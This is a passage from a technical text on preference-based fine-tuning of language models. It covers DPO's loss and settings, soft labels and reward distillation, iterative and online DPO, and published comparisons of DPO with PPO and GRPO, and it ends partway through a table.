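Here ∇ log π is the direction in which moving the parameters raises a response's log-probability fastest. Each step goes against the gradient. The factor σ(−z) is the weight described earlier, which starts at one half and is larger for pairs the policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weight, some of the model's summaries of Reddit posts became little more than the word "when" repeated.

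The weight falls more slowly when β is smaller, so a pair keeps changing the policy for longer. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit gap is then 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the weight has only fallen to 0.47. It reaches 0.12 at a gap of 2, when the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of e²⁰. For two 400-token responses, this happens if the average token becomes about 2.5% more probable in the chosen response and 2.5% less probable in the rejected one. With β at 0.01, reaching the same weight requires ten times the change in log-probability.

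β also multiplies the whole gradient, but this matters less than it seems. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. The learning rate then sets the length of each step, and the number of passes sets how many steps there are.

Published settings fall in a narrow range. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) makes a single pass through the data in each of its three set-ups in the table.

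| Source | Policy and task | β | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Models up to 6 billion parameters | 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, mathematics | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, general instructions | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
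| Zhang, Zhou and Cai | Pythia, 2.8 billion, dialogue | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| Zhang, Zhou and Cai | Mistral, 7 billion, general instructions | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 |
| Zhang, Zhou and Cai | Llama 3, 8 billion, general instructions | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 |

Training can still diverge suddenly at these settings. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that this happened less often with a larger Adam epsilon, a small constant in the denominator of the optimiser's update. Its explanation is that when the gradient is close to zero, a very small epsilon makes Adam scale it up to a normal-sized step, so noise changes the policy. The mathematics runs used an epsilon of 10⁻⁴, and the general instruction runs used 10⁻⁸.

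### What a hard label leaves out

In the three-response example, C has an 88% chance of winning a comparison with A. A developer can always mark C as chosen, which is a hard label, or draw the label at random, marking C as chosen 88% of the time and A the other 12%. Random labels imitate the human choices that the derivation of DPO assumes. The table shows the loss under each method when β is 1.

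| Implicit gap, C minus A | Probability of C ÷ probability of A | Loss, C always chosen | Average loss, random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.313 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.127 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 0.049 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 59 | 0.007 | 0.603 |
| 10 | 8,811 | below 0.001 | 1.192 |

With random labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2, where C is about three times as probable as A, the same ratio as in the KL-regularised optimum (0.529 to 0.179). With hard labels, the loss has no minimum, so every further step makes A less probable. The loss would also keep falling without a minimum for a pair with a reward gap of 0.1.

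The problem affects any dataset in which a reward model decides the labels. An implicit reward equal to the reward model's score ranks every pair correctly, and multiplying it by 10 or 100 lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues proved a similar result for human labels in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). If each response appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, the loss approaches its minimum only as the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses grows to infinity. β can slow the policy's progress towards this solution but can't change the solution. The loss can approach its minimum while the chosen responses become less probable.

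In practice, training ends long before the gap becomes infinite, so hard labels often work with a low learning rate and a single pass over the pairs.

### Soft labels and reward distillation

Random labels restore the right target on average, but a flexible policy can memorise the individual draws, including the 12% that favour A. A soft label avoids the draw by putting the probability into the loss:

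loss = −p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z), where p = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

This is the average loss over infinitely many random draws. The weight in the gradient becomes p − σ(z), which is positive while the implicit gap is too small, zero at the target and negative beyond it. At the first step, the pair of C and A has a weight of 0.38. A pair with a reward gap of 0.1 has a weight of 0.02, so near-ties hardly move the policy and a developer has less need to filter them out.

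A soft label on C and A fixes only the ratio of their probabilities. If the pairs also connect B to the others, minimising the loss gives exactly the optimal policy calculated earlier. In general, the pairs must link all the responses the policy might give, which no real dataset does.

Fisch and colleagues match the reward gap directly. Their method, reward model distillation, replaces the DPO loss with a squared difference:

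loss = ( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] − [ β log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )²

For C and A, the loss is zero when the implicit gap is 2, whichever response comes first. If the loss is zero for every pair of responses, the implicit reward equals the reward model's score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, which is the condition for the KL-regularised optimum. The proof doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model and holds for any finite reward. The reward model can be much larger than the policy, and it only has to score the training data once.

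The scale of the scores matters in both methods, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. The squared loss is more sensitive to extreme scores. If the implicit gap is 2 short of its target, the squared error is 4 whether the target is 2 or 12, whereas the soft-label loss barely changes between gaps of 10 and 12. A developer should therefore first check the reward model's calibration on held-out human choices, and can divide all the reward gaps by a constant if the model is overconfident.

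### What distillation gained

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on misleading data. They relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model, then selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across the sets. For each set, they trained a new reward model and distilled it into a small PaLM 2 policy. They tried seven values of β from 0.01 to 100, trained for about five passes, and judged the policy's summaries by the oracle's score.

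Distillation beat DPO whenever the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer. These sets were the hardest because the oracle tends to favour longer summaries. On these sets, the best method was usually a version of distillation with five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. It matches the policy to the closest reward model on each batch and penalises moving away from the reference model. The closest reward model often had the opposite length bias to the policy's training data. However, the researchers knew which bias to vary, and an ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training gave no gain.

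On ordinary helpfulness data, the distilled policy's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared. A language model judge preferred it to the SFT model 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO, and the two tied when compared directly.

### DP3O: mixing hard and soft labels

Zhang, Zhou and Cai start from human preference pairs, train a Bradley-Terry reward model on them, and use its probabilities as soft labels for the same pairs. Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), keeps part of the original human label:

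target probability = α + (1 − α) · p

Here p is the reward model's probability that the human-chosen response wins. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 gives pure soft labels. For C and A with α at 0.5, the target rises from 0.88 to 0.94 and the best implicit gap from 2 to 2.76. The human label protects against the reward model's errors because the two can disagree. When the reward model made the labels, they never disagree with it, so a positive α only makes them more confident.

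The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 4,700 dialogue prompts. A larger "gold" reward model labelled the data and judged the results in place of people. In two harder versions, the researchers flipped 30% or 45% of the labels. The win rates are averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
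|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DPO, same soft label for every pair | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 0.91 hours |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, after round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, after round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, after round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

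DP3O did better than every other method that used only the original pairs. Giving all pairs the same soft label lowered the win rate, so the gain must come from the differences between pairs. Without added noise, iterative DPO finished 4.7 points ahead of DP3O but took 72% more training time, although the paper describes DP3O as matching it.

The gain was smaller with larger models. On AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, the length-controlled win rate was 17.6% for DP3O, 15.1% for DPO and 16.6% for reward distillation. With Llama 3, it was 19.3% for DP3O, 18.2% for DPO and 17.3% for reward distillation. The researchers took most of the baseline results from another paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of these gaps.

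These experiments may also help explain why a reward model helps when DPO could learn from the same choices. Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same pairs, with the labels replaced by coin flips. After three passes, DPO had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, compared with about 103 million in the policy's, so DPO can fit random patterns in the data that the reward model tends not to fit. With real labels, the reward model's probabilities were also closer to the true ones than DPO's were.

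A developer who labels pairs by score can use soft labels without extra data or computation. Experiments so far support soft labels mainly where the preference labels are noisy or biased.

### DDO-RM: using every candidate

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses discards the others. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, instead use the scores to build a target distribution over all the candidates for a prompt. The policy's current probabilities for the candidates, rescaled to add up to 1, are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the target for candidate i is

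qᵢ = pᵢ · exp( η rᵢ / τ ) / ( sum of the same product over all candidates )

Training then minimises the cross-entropy −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which pulls the policy towards the target. The ratio of the temperature τ to the step size η replaces β. If candidates A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and τ/η is 1, the targets are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, as in the optimal policy. In practice, the method calculates pᵢ from each response's average log-probability per token, so that long responses don't get a low pᵢ merely because of their length.

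Unlike DPO, which uses a frozen reference model, the algorithm calculates the target from the current policy at each update. As the policy approaches one target, the next target moves further towards the highest score, so the developer has to limit drift by stopping training in time.

The evidence for DDO-RM is thin. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model and measured how often it assigned a higher average log-probability to the better response in held-out pairs. Averaged over three runs, the model scored 56.0% with DDO-RM and 52.4% with DPO, where guessing would give 50%. Each prompt had only two candidates, so the experiment didn't test the method's main advantage. The researchers also didn't evaluate any generated text or compare DDO-RM with RL using the same reward model.

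### Iterative DPO

All these methods can make one pass over fixed responses, but the responses become outdated as the policy changes. Iterative DPO replaces them between rounds:

1. Take a set of prompts, preferably new ones, and sample several responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score the responses with the reward model.
3. Form pairs and apply any filters.
4. Train the policy on the new pairs with the DPO loss, usually for one pass.
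5. Keep the old reference model or replace it with the policy just trained, then return to step 1.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai split the prompts into thirds and ran one round of training on each. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The three rounds together therefore used each prompt once, as a single pass of ordinary DPO does. The first round's win rate was low partly because the policy had trained on only a third of the prompts by then.

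Their experiment also separates the effect of fresh responses from that of the reward model. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 63.3%. Labelling fresh responses with the policy's own implicit reward raised the final win rate to 66.8%, and labelling them with the reward model instead raised it to 72.7%. Using soft labels in each round raised it further, to 74.3%.

### Whether to update the reference model

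With a fixed reference model, β limits the policy's total distance from its starting point. If the developer replaces the reference after every round, β limits only the distance covered in that round. Suppose each round reaches its optimum with the same reward model and the same β. After T rounds, the policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( T · r(x, y) / β )

If the reference is updated after each round, the optimal policy after T rounds is the same as the optimum for a single round with β divided by T. In the three-response example, the probability of C rises from 0.20 to 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.93 after three. A developer who updates the reference effectively lowers β each time, and may want to raise β in later rounds to compensate.

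Practitioners usually update the reference model because a fixed one can stall training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a paper on training models that interpret images, considers chosen responses that the original reference would almost never give.

As the policy learns to favour the preferred response in a pair, the implicit reward gap between the two responses becomes very large and the pair's weight in the gradient approaches zero. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* recommends replacing the reference model with the current policy, which resets the gap to zero and the weight to one half.

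Updating also makes mistakes harder to undo. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy labels distort the policy in one round, the distorted policy becomes the standard for the next, and the errors can grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) shows this build-up with personality traits such as misanthropy. Over repeated cycles of DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, traits grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Iterative DPO can use restarts too, by generating responses with the latest policy and training the original SFT model on the resulting pairs.

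Whether the reference model is updated during training varies with the task. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features inside another language model, ran two rounds and used the first round's model as the reference for the second. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* updated the reference in its mathematics runs, because response lengths could collapse otherwise, but kept it fixed in its general-instruction runs.

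Training in rounds may also fail to converge. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, under some settings, iterative DPO oscillates forever if preferences form a cycle, like those of the three people who ranked three responses differently. A single Bradley-Terry reward model can't produce cyclic preferences, so the risk arises mainly when people or a pairwise judge label each round's pairs directly.

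### Online DPO

Iterative DPO becomes online DPO when each round consists of a single update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* treats offline and online DPO as one procedure in which s is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Offline DPO never refreshes that model, online DPO has s = 1, and anything in between is "semi-online". The general-instruction runs paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest, while the mathematics runs paired correct answers with incorrect ones.

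| Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| 100 | too unstable | 58.9% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | not reported |
| 1 (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Refreshing every ten updates gave nearly all the benefit on general instructions, and every hundred was enough in mathematics. However, the offline result for general instructions may understate what a fixed dataset can do. Those runs used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates of 32 pairs each. If the offline run made one pair per prompt, it trained repeatedly on about 1,000 pairs, while the online run trained on up to 48,000 different ones.

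Semi-online training is also easier to run than online DPO, which has to copy the new parameters to the generating machines after every update and wait for fresh responses. With s at 10, those machines can generate responses to the prompts for ten updates in parallel. The experiments used 32 GPUs for training and eight more for generating and scoring responses. Iterative DPO with a few long rounds doesn't need generation and training to be coordinated this way, because the developer can generate, score and train as separate jobs.

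### When further rounds stop helping

In the noise-free experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, the second round added 20.6 points and the third 10.9. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite formal mathematical proofs, used more rounds. One measure of proof quality peaked after the second round and two others after the third, before levelling off or getting worse. The paper attributes this to the model having already learned the most common improvements, which left narrower and noisier examples to learn from.

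Two or three rounds are therefore a reasonable plan. The last version isn't necessarily the best, so the developer should save the policy after each round and compare the saved versions on held-out prompts, using people or a judge other than the reward model that made the pairs.

### When the reward model needs new human labels

The reward model was trained on responses from earlier models, and each round moves the policy's responses further from those. The KL penalty limits this drift, but less so if the developer keeps replacing the reference model.

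The noisy-label experiments give indirect evidence of the danger. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward model was still good enough that every round improved the policy. With 45% flipped, the win rate fell to 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three, far below the 37.6% of ordinary DPO on the same labels. Fresh responses can't make up for a reward model that ranks them badly, and more rounds make the policy worse. Those reward models were poor from the start, though, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a good one becomes outdated.

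The practical test is to repeat the earlier accuracy check after each round, with new pairs from the latest policy and new human judgements. With 400 comparisons in each round and an accuracy of about 66%, the standard error of each accuracy estimate is 2.4 points, so a fall of less than about 7 points between two rounds could be chance. Calibration should also be checked after each round, especially with soft labels. If people agree with the reward model only 70% of the time on pairs where it predicts 88%, its reward gaps are too wide for the new responses.

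If accuracy has clearly fallen, the developer can add the new comparisons to the reward model's training data, holding some back for the next check. Retraining changes the scale of the scores, so the developer must set any gap threshold again and rescore older pairs before reusing them. Accuracy can also fall when the reward model has not become worse. As the policy improves, its responses may become more alike, and people will then agree less with one another too. Having two people judge some of the same pairs shows whether the reward model has become worse or the comparisons have become harder.

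## Reinforcement learning and DPO compared on the same reward model

A developer with a reward model and a set of prompts can use the model's scores to build preference pairs for DPO, or use them directly as rewards in PPO or GRPO. RL often does better in experiments, although in theory the choice should not matter because DPO is derived from the same objective. Much of RL's lead comes from training on newly generated responses, which DPO can also do.

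### When the two methods have the same solution

The KL-penalised objective has one best policy, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). RL searches for this policy directly. DPO also reaches it if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough to represent the right answer, and the pairs link all the responses the policy might give. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods do equally well under these conditions, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

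DPO and RL have the same solution when preferences between responses follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by the reward model. Hard labels, which always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred, don't meet this condition, so standard DPO on such pairs has no solution in common with RL. Soft labels restore the common solution by using the probabilities themselves as training targets.

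Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the best policy for the RL objective to give the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the worse response or β is large. In the three-response example with β at 5, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.43 and C only 0.26, although C has the higher reward.

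However, DPO has the same solution in this case. With Bradley-Terry labels, its loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap between C and A is 2, and at β = 5 that gap corresponds to exactly these probabilities. The condition therefore describes when both methods would leave the worse response more likely, not when their solutions diverge.

### When a model cannot represent the answer

In practice, policies and reward models have limited capacity, and one may be more limited than the other. For example, OpenAI trained the largest InstructGPT policy, with 175 billion parameters, against a reward model with 6 billion. Shi and colleagues worked out whether reinforcement learning or DPO performs better under each kind of limit, still assuming unlimited data.

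| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RL is at least as good | Either can win |

A small change to the three-response example shows why RL does better when the policy is limited. Suppose the policy must keep B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 2, C has a reward of 6 instead of 2, and β is 1. The best such policy gives B and C a combined probability of 0.95, for an objective of 2.36. DPO, trained on unlimited pairs from the reference model with Bradley-Terry labels, gives them 0.84, for an objective of 2.26. DPO learns only from how often each response wins. C beats A 88% of the time with a reward of 2 and 99.8% of the time with a reward of 6, so the labels barely reflect the tripling of C's reward. Shi and colleagues prove that sampling new pairs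 during training does not always close this kind of gap.

If the reward model is weaker than the policy model, RL maximises the wrong score, while DPO can learn directly from the human choices. When both models are limited in equivalent ways, RL and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on 10,000 safety-related prompts, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only the last block and output layer of a copy of the SFT model. Averaged over three runs, RL did better with the weak policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model. With both weak, RL did worse, which they attribute to the very poor reward model.

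DPO beat RL when the reward model was weak, but DPO's labels came from the true reward, while RL used the weak model's scores. The result therefore does not apply to pairs labelled by the weak model, because its errors would affect DPO too. The experiment also provides little evidence about PPO, because the RL version used a squared loss on pairs of fresh responses, similar to reward distillation, for stability.

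### Why DPO needs more data than a reward model

With limited data, DPO has a harder task than a reward model, even if the two networks are the same size. A reward model judges a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to learn how promising each unfinished response is. For a token that is not the last, Shi and colleagues give the value that DPO must learn as

β · log( average of exp( value of the next token / β ) )

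where the average runs over the reference model's next tokens, and the value of the last token is the reward itself.

Suppose that after a certain opening word, the reference model finishes the response well 20% of the time, for a reward of 2, and badly 80% of the time, for a reward of 0. With β at 1, the opening word has a value of log(0.2 · e² + 0.8), or 0.82. If the reference model finished well 60% of the time, the same word would have a value of 1.58. The reward model has to learn the same function in both cases, but DPO's target also depends on the reference model's probabilities.

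Shi and colleagues proved this for a task with two-token responses. The first token has d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model limited to k features has an error of about k · log(d) / n, while DPO's error is at least about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these come to 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors. The result depends on a search for the best k features that is impractical at scale. A practical version of the reward model has a weaker guarantee, which doesn't beat DPO's lower bound at the large sample sizes where that bound applies.

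The pattern also appears in training. Shi and colleagues started from the same SFT model and trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, using between 1,000 and 9,000 of them. When data were scarce, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, for both overall quality and safety labels.

### The puzzle of the redundant reward model

A reward model trained on human choices contains no information about people beyond what is in those choices. Sampling from the policy adds none, because the reward model labels the new samples. DPO on the original pairs should therefore do at least as well as any procedure that goes through a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that the two approaches produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and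 the optimisation is exact.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. In one version, they ran DPO on the human pairs. In the other, they trained a reward model on those pairs, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the SFT model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. Both versions used the same starting SFT model, loss, settings and number of updates. The researchers call the second version online DPO, but they made its pairs once, before training, so it follows the basic procedure of sampling, scoring, pairing and training.

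GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the version with the reward model won by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about the same with smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. Another round of sampling and scoring also improved the policy trained on the human pairs, without any new human labels. The same was true when the GPT-4o judge was replaced with a measure of how well the policy fitted the recorded preferences, including a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

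Swamy and colleagues reviewed the existing explanations for the gap. One, which Tang and colleagues reached in 2024 by ruling out others, is that responses from the policy itself are more useful for training. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how such responses help, when their labels are only the reward model's predictions. They tested the other explanations as follows.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
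|---|---|---|
| DPO on human pairs fails to keep the policy near the reference model | Use the same DPO penalty in both versions | The gap remained |
| Extra labelled samples make optimisation easier | Add prompts from the SFT data, nearly tripling the number of pairs | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models learn more than policies from varied data | Use only pairs of summaries from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o | A round with the reward model still improved the DPO policy |
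| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Compare a reward model with DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs and in best-of-n sampling | The reward model was better at both |

The last result only partly supports the explanation. The reward model was also better on familiar kinds of responses, so something had made it easier to learn.

### Judging is simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The first stage trains a reward model, which finds a fairly simple rule for judging summaries. The second stage then considers only policies that are optimal under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies. DPO on the human pairs has to search the whole set, so it is more prone to error when data are finite. DPO writes the policy as a reward function, but this does not make the search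 easier, because that function still has to represent the value of every unfinished response.

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as good as those picked by a reward model the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that, for this task, judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when responses are very short, because generating them is then hardly more complex than judging them. With two-word summaries, a round with the reward model raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. The gap should also close when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues created such a task by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference, and anyone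 who knew it could copy it. A round with the reward model brought no improvement on this task, while another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly. Unlimited preference data should close the gap too, but the available dataset was too small to show any narrowing.

These results could have other causes. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve, and a learned reward model may predict ROUGE-L badly. One test also counts against the explanation. When the original pairs were summaries from the SFT model, a single round with the reward model did only about as well as DPO on those pairs. If simpler judging were the full explanation, the reward model should have helped here too. The 10 to 12 points therefore probably also reflect the poor fit between the policy and the human preference pairs, whose summaries came from other models.

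### Three differences between RL and DPO

A comparison of RL with DPO usually changes several things at once. RL generates new responses throughout training, while offline DPO uses a fixed set. RL uses the reward model's scores, while DPO uses only which response in a pair scored higher. The two methods also have different losses, so they would update the model differently even if given the same information.

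The gradients show how the last two differences work. For two fresh responses from the policy, let Δr be the gap between their scores and Δr̂ the gap between their implicit rewards. Following the gradient of the KL-penalised RL objective moves the policy along

∇ log π(y₁) − ∇ log π(y₂)

with a weight proportional to Δr − Δr̂. DPO moves it in the same direction. With soft labels, its weight is proportional to σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂), and with hard labels it is proportional to 1 − σ(Δr̂). At the start of training Δr̂ is zero, which gives these weights:

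| Reward gap | RL | DPO with soft labels | DPO with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

RL gives a reward gap of 6 three times as much weight as a gap of 2. DPO with soft labels gives it slightly more weight, and standard DPO weights both gaps equally. When the gaps are small, soft-label DPO is nearly the same as RL apart from a constant factor. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with suitable sampling approximates the RL objective, with an error that can grow with the size of the rewards. In their experiment with a perfect reward model and an unrestricted policy, they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RL had a clear advantage at 4.

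Giving more weight to large reward gaps helps only if those gaps reflect real differences in quality. If the reward model mistakenly gives a response a very high score, RL reinforces the mistake in proportion to its size, while DPO limits the influence of any one pair.

Practical RL algorithms also use more of the responses. The eight scores in the earlier example have a mean of 0.7, so GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the responses weights from −1.9 to 1.5 and changes the probability of all eight. DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses discards the other six.

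### Early comparisons with PPO

The first comparison appeared in the original DPO paper. In its film review experiment, the sentiment classifier that labelled DPO's pairs also supplied the rewards for one version of PPO, while a second version used a reward model trained on the pairs. DPO reached a higher average score than either version of PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model.

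Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and had only three passes of training. But a weak reward model cannot explain why DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores. PPO's settings are a more likely cause. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO consistently beat DPO once they used large batches, normalised the estimates of how much better each outcome was than expected, and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper also found that DPO can drift towards responses outside its training data, and that iterative DPO may be better than a single round.

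*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods on the same preference data, using Tulu 2 models. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning methods, the study's main results were an 8% improvement from better preference data and a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. These are the largest gains, not averages, but they suggest that a developer should improve the data before changing the algorithm.

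In these two 2024 studies, PPO trained on newly generated responses, while DPO trained mostly on a fixed set. Any of the three differences between the methods could therefore explain PPO's better results.

### Comparisons with GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* separates the effect of fresh data from the other differences between DPO and GRPO. Its online DPO and GRPO runs started from the same Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and generated new responses at every update. Both took their scores from the reward model Athene-RM-8B for general instructions and from an automatic check of the final answer for mathematics. The runs differed only in their loss and in how they used the scores.

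| Test | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | 53.2% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | 39.4% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 as judge | 38.3 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Math500 | 53.7% | 58.7% | 58.1% |
| NuminaMath | 36.4% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| AMC23 | 28.8% | 32.9% | 33.6% |

Moving from fixed to fresh responses raised DPO's results by 12 to 30 points on general instructions and by 3 to 5 points in mathematics. Moving from online DPO to GRPO changed results by at most 8 points, and online DPO usually did better. In mathematics, the two differed by no more than about one standard error. Fresh data mattered far more than the choice between pairs and scores, even allowing for the small number of prompts behind the offline result on general instructions.

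The comparison does not prove that online DPO is better than GRPO. The standard errors in mathematics reflect variation among test answers, not among repeated training runs. GRPO also used a smaller KL coefficient (0.001) than DPO (0.01 on general instructions and 0.1 in mathematics), so it could move further from the reference model.

Further runs in mathematics tested whether DPO loses anything by discarding most of the responses in each group. Training on every combination of a correct and an incorrect answer worked about as well as training on one random pair, and adding GRPO's loss to DPO's made no clear difference. For GRPO, raising the number of responses per problem from four to eight improved accuracy on Math500 from 55.7% to 58.1%, and 12 responses gave 57.6%. However, because answers were scored only as correct or incorrect, every pair had the same reward gap, so DPO had no information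 about gap size to lose. The general-instruction runs are the better test of whether scores help, and GRPO led on only one of four measures in those runs.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, studied a different task. They trained models to read two to five programs, write out their reasoning and pick the program that works, with rewards based on the results of running the programs. They compared DPO on a fixed dataset, GRPO with fresh responses at every update, and a version of GRPO that uses less compute by making several updates on each batch of responses. All three had the same number of updates. Accuracy is averaged over four test sets, where random guessing scores 32.1%, and the compute for DPO includes making its dataset.

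| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Cost per update | Accuracy, 14 billion parameters | Cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed data | 21.1% | $5.95 | 73.9% | $7.09 |
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 39.0% | $4.32 | 75.3% | $31.14 |
| GRPO, fresh responses | 44.4% | $7.81 | 80.5% | $36.99 |

The small DPO model did worse than guessing because only 43% of its outputs contained a readable answer. At 14 billion parameters, DPO came within 7 points of GRPO at about a fifth of the cost. On the hardest test set, where the wrong programs were nearly right, DPO scored 67.6% and GRPO 66.8%. RL's greater advantage with the small model fits what Shi and colleagues predicted for limited policies, though unreadable output is a cruder failure than the one they analysed. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested a method that generates fresh responses but learns only from the correct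 ones. It scored about 12.6 points below GRPO at every size, so examples of bad responses, which DPO also uses, are important for training.

Reusing each batch for several updates lowered GRPO's score by 5 to 10 points. This seems to conflict with *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, where refreshing the responses every ten updates worked about as well as refreshing them after every update. Venkatkrishna and colleagues point to differences in the starting models and in the version of GRPO. The earlier experiments also reused older responses only with DPO, whose loss does not depend on which model wrote them, and this may be a simpler explanation. GRPO estimates an average over the current policy's responses, and older samples distort that estimate. Delay may therefore harm DPO less than GRPO, but neither study ran both algorithms with the same delay.

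Other recent evidence is anecdotal. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a language model for statistics, reports trying GRPO first, finding it unstable and complex, and getting better results with DPO. The comparison did not match the data or the rewards, so it shows only that GRPO can be hard to get working in a small project.

### Memory, generation and stability

The methods differ in which networks must be available during training and in how many responses each update uses.

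| Method | Networks needed during training | When responses are generated | Responses used in an update, per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
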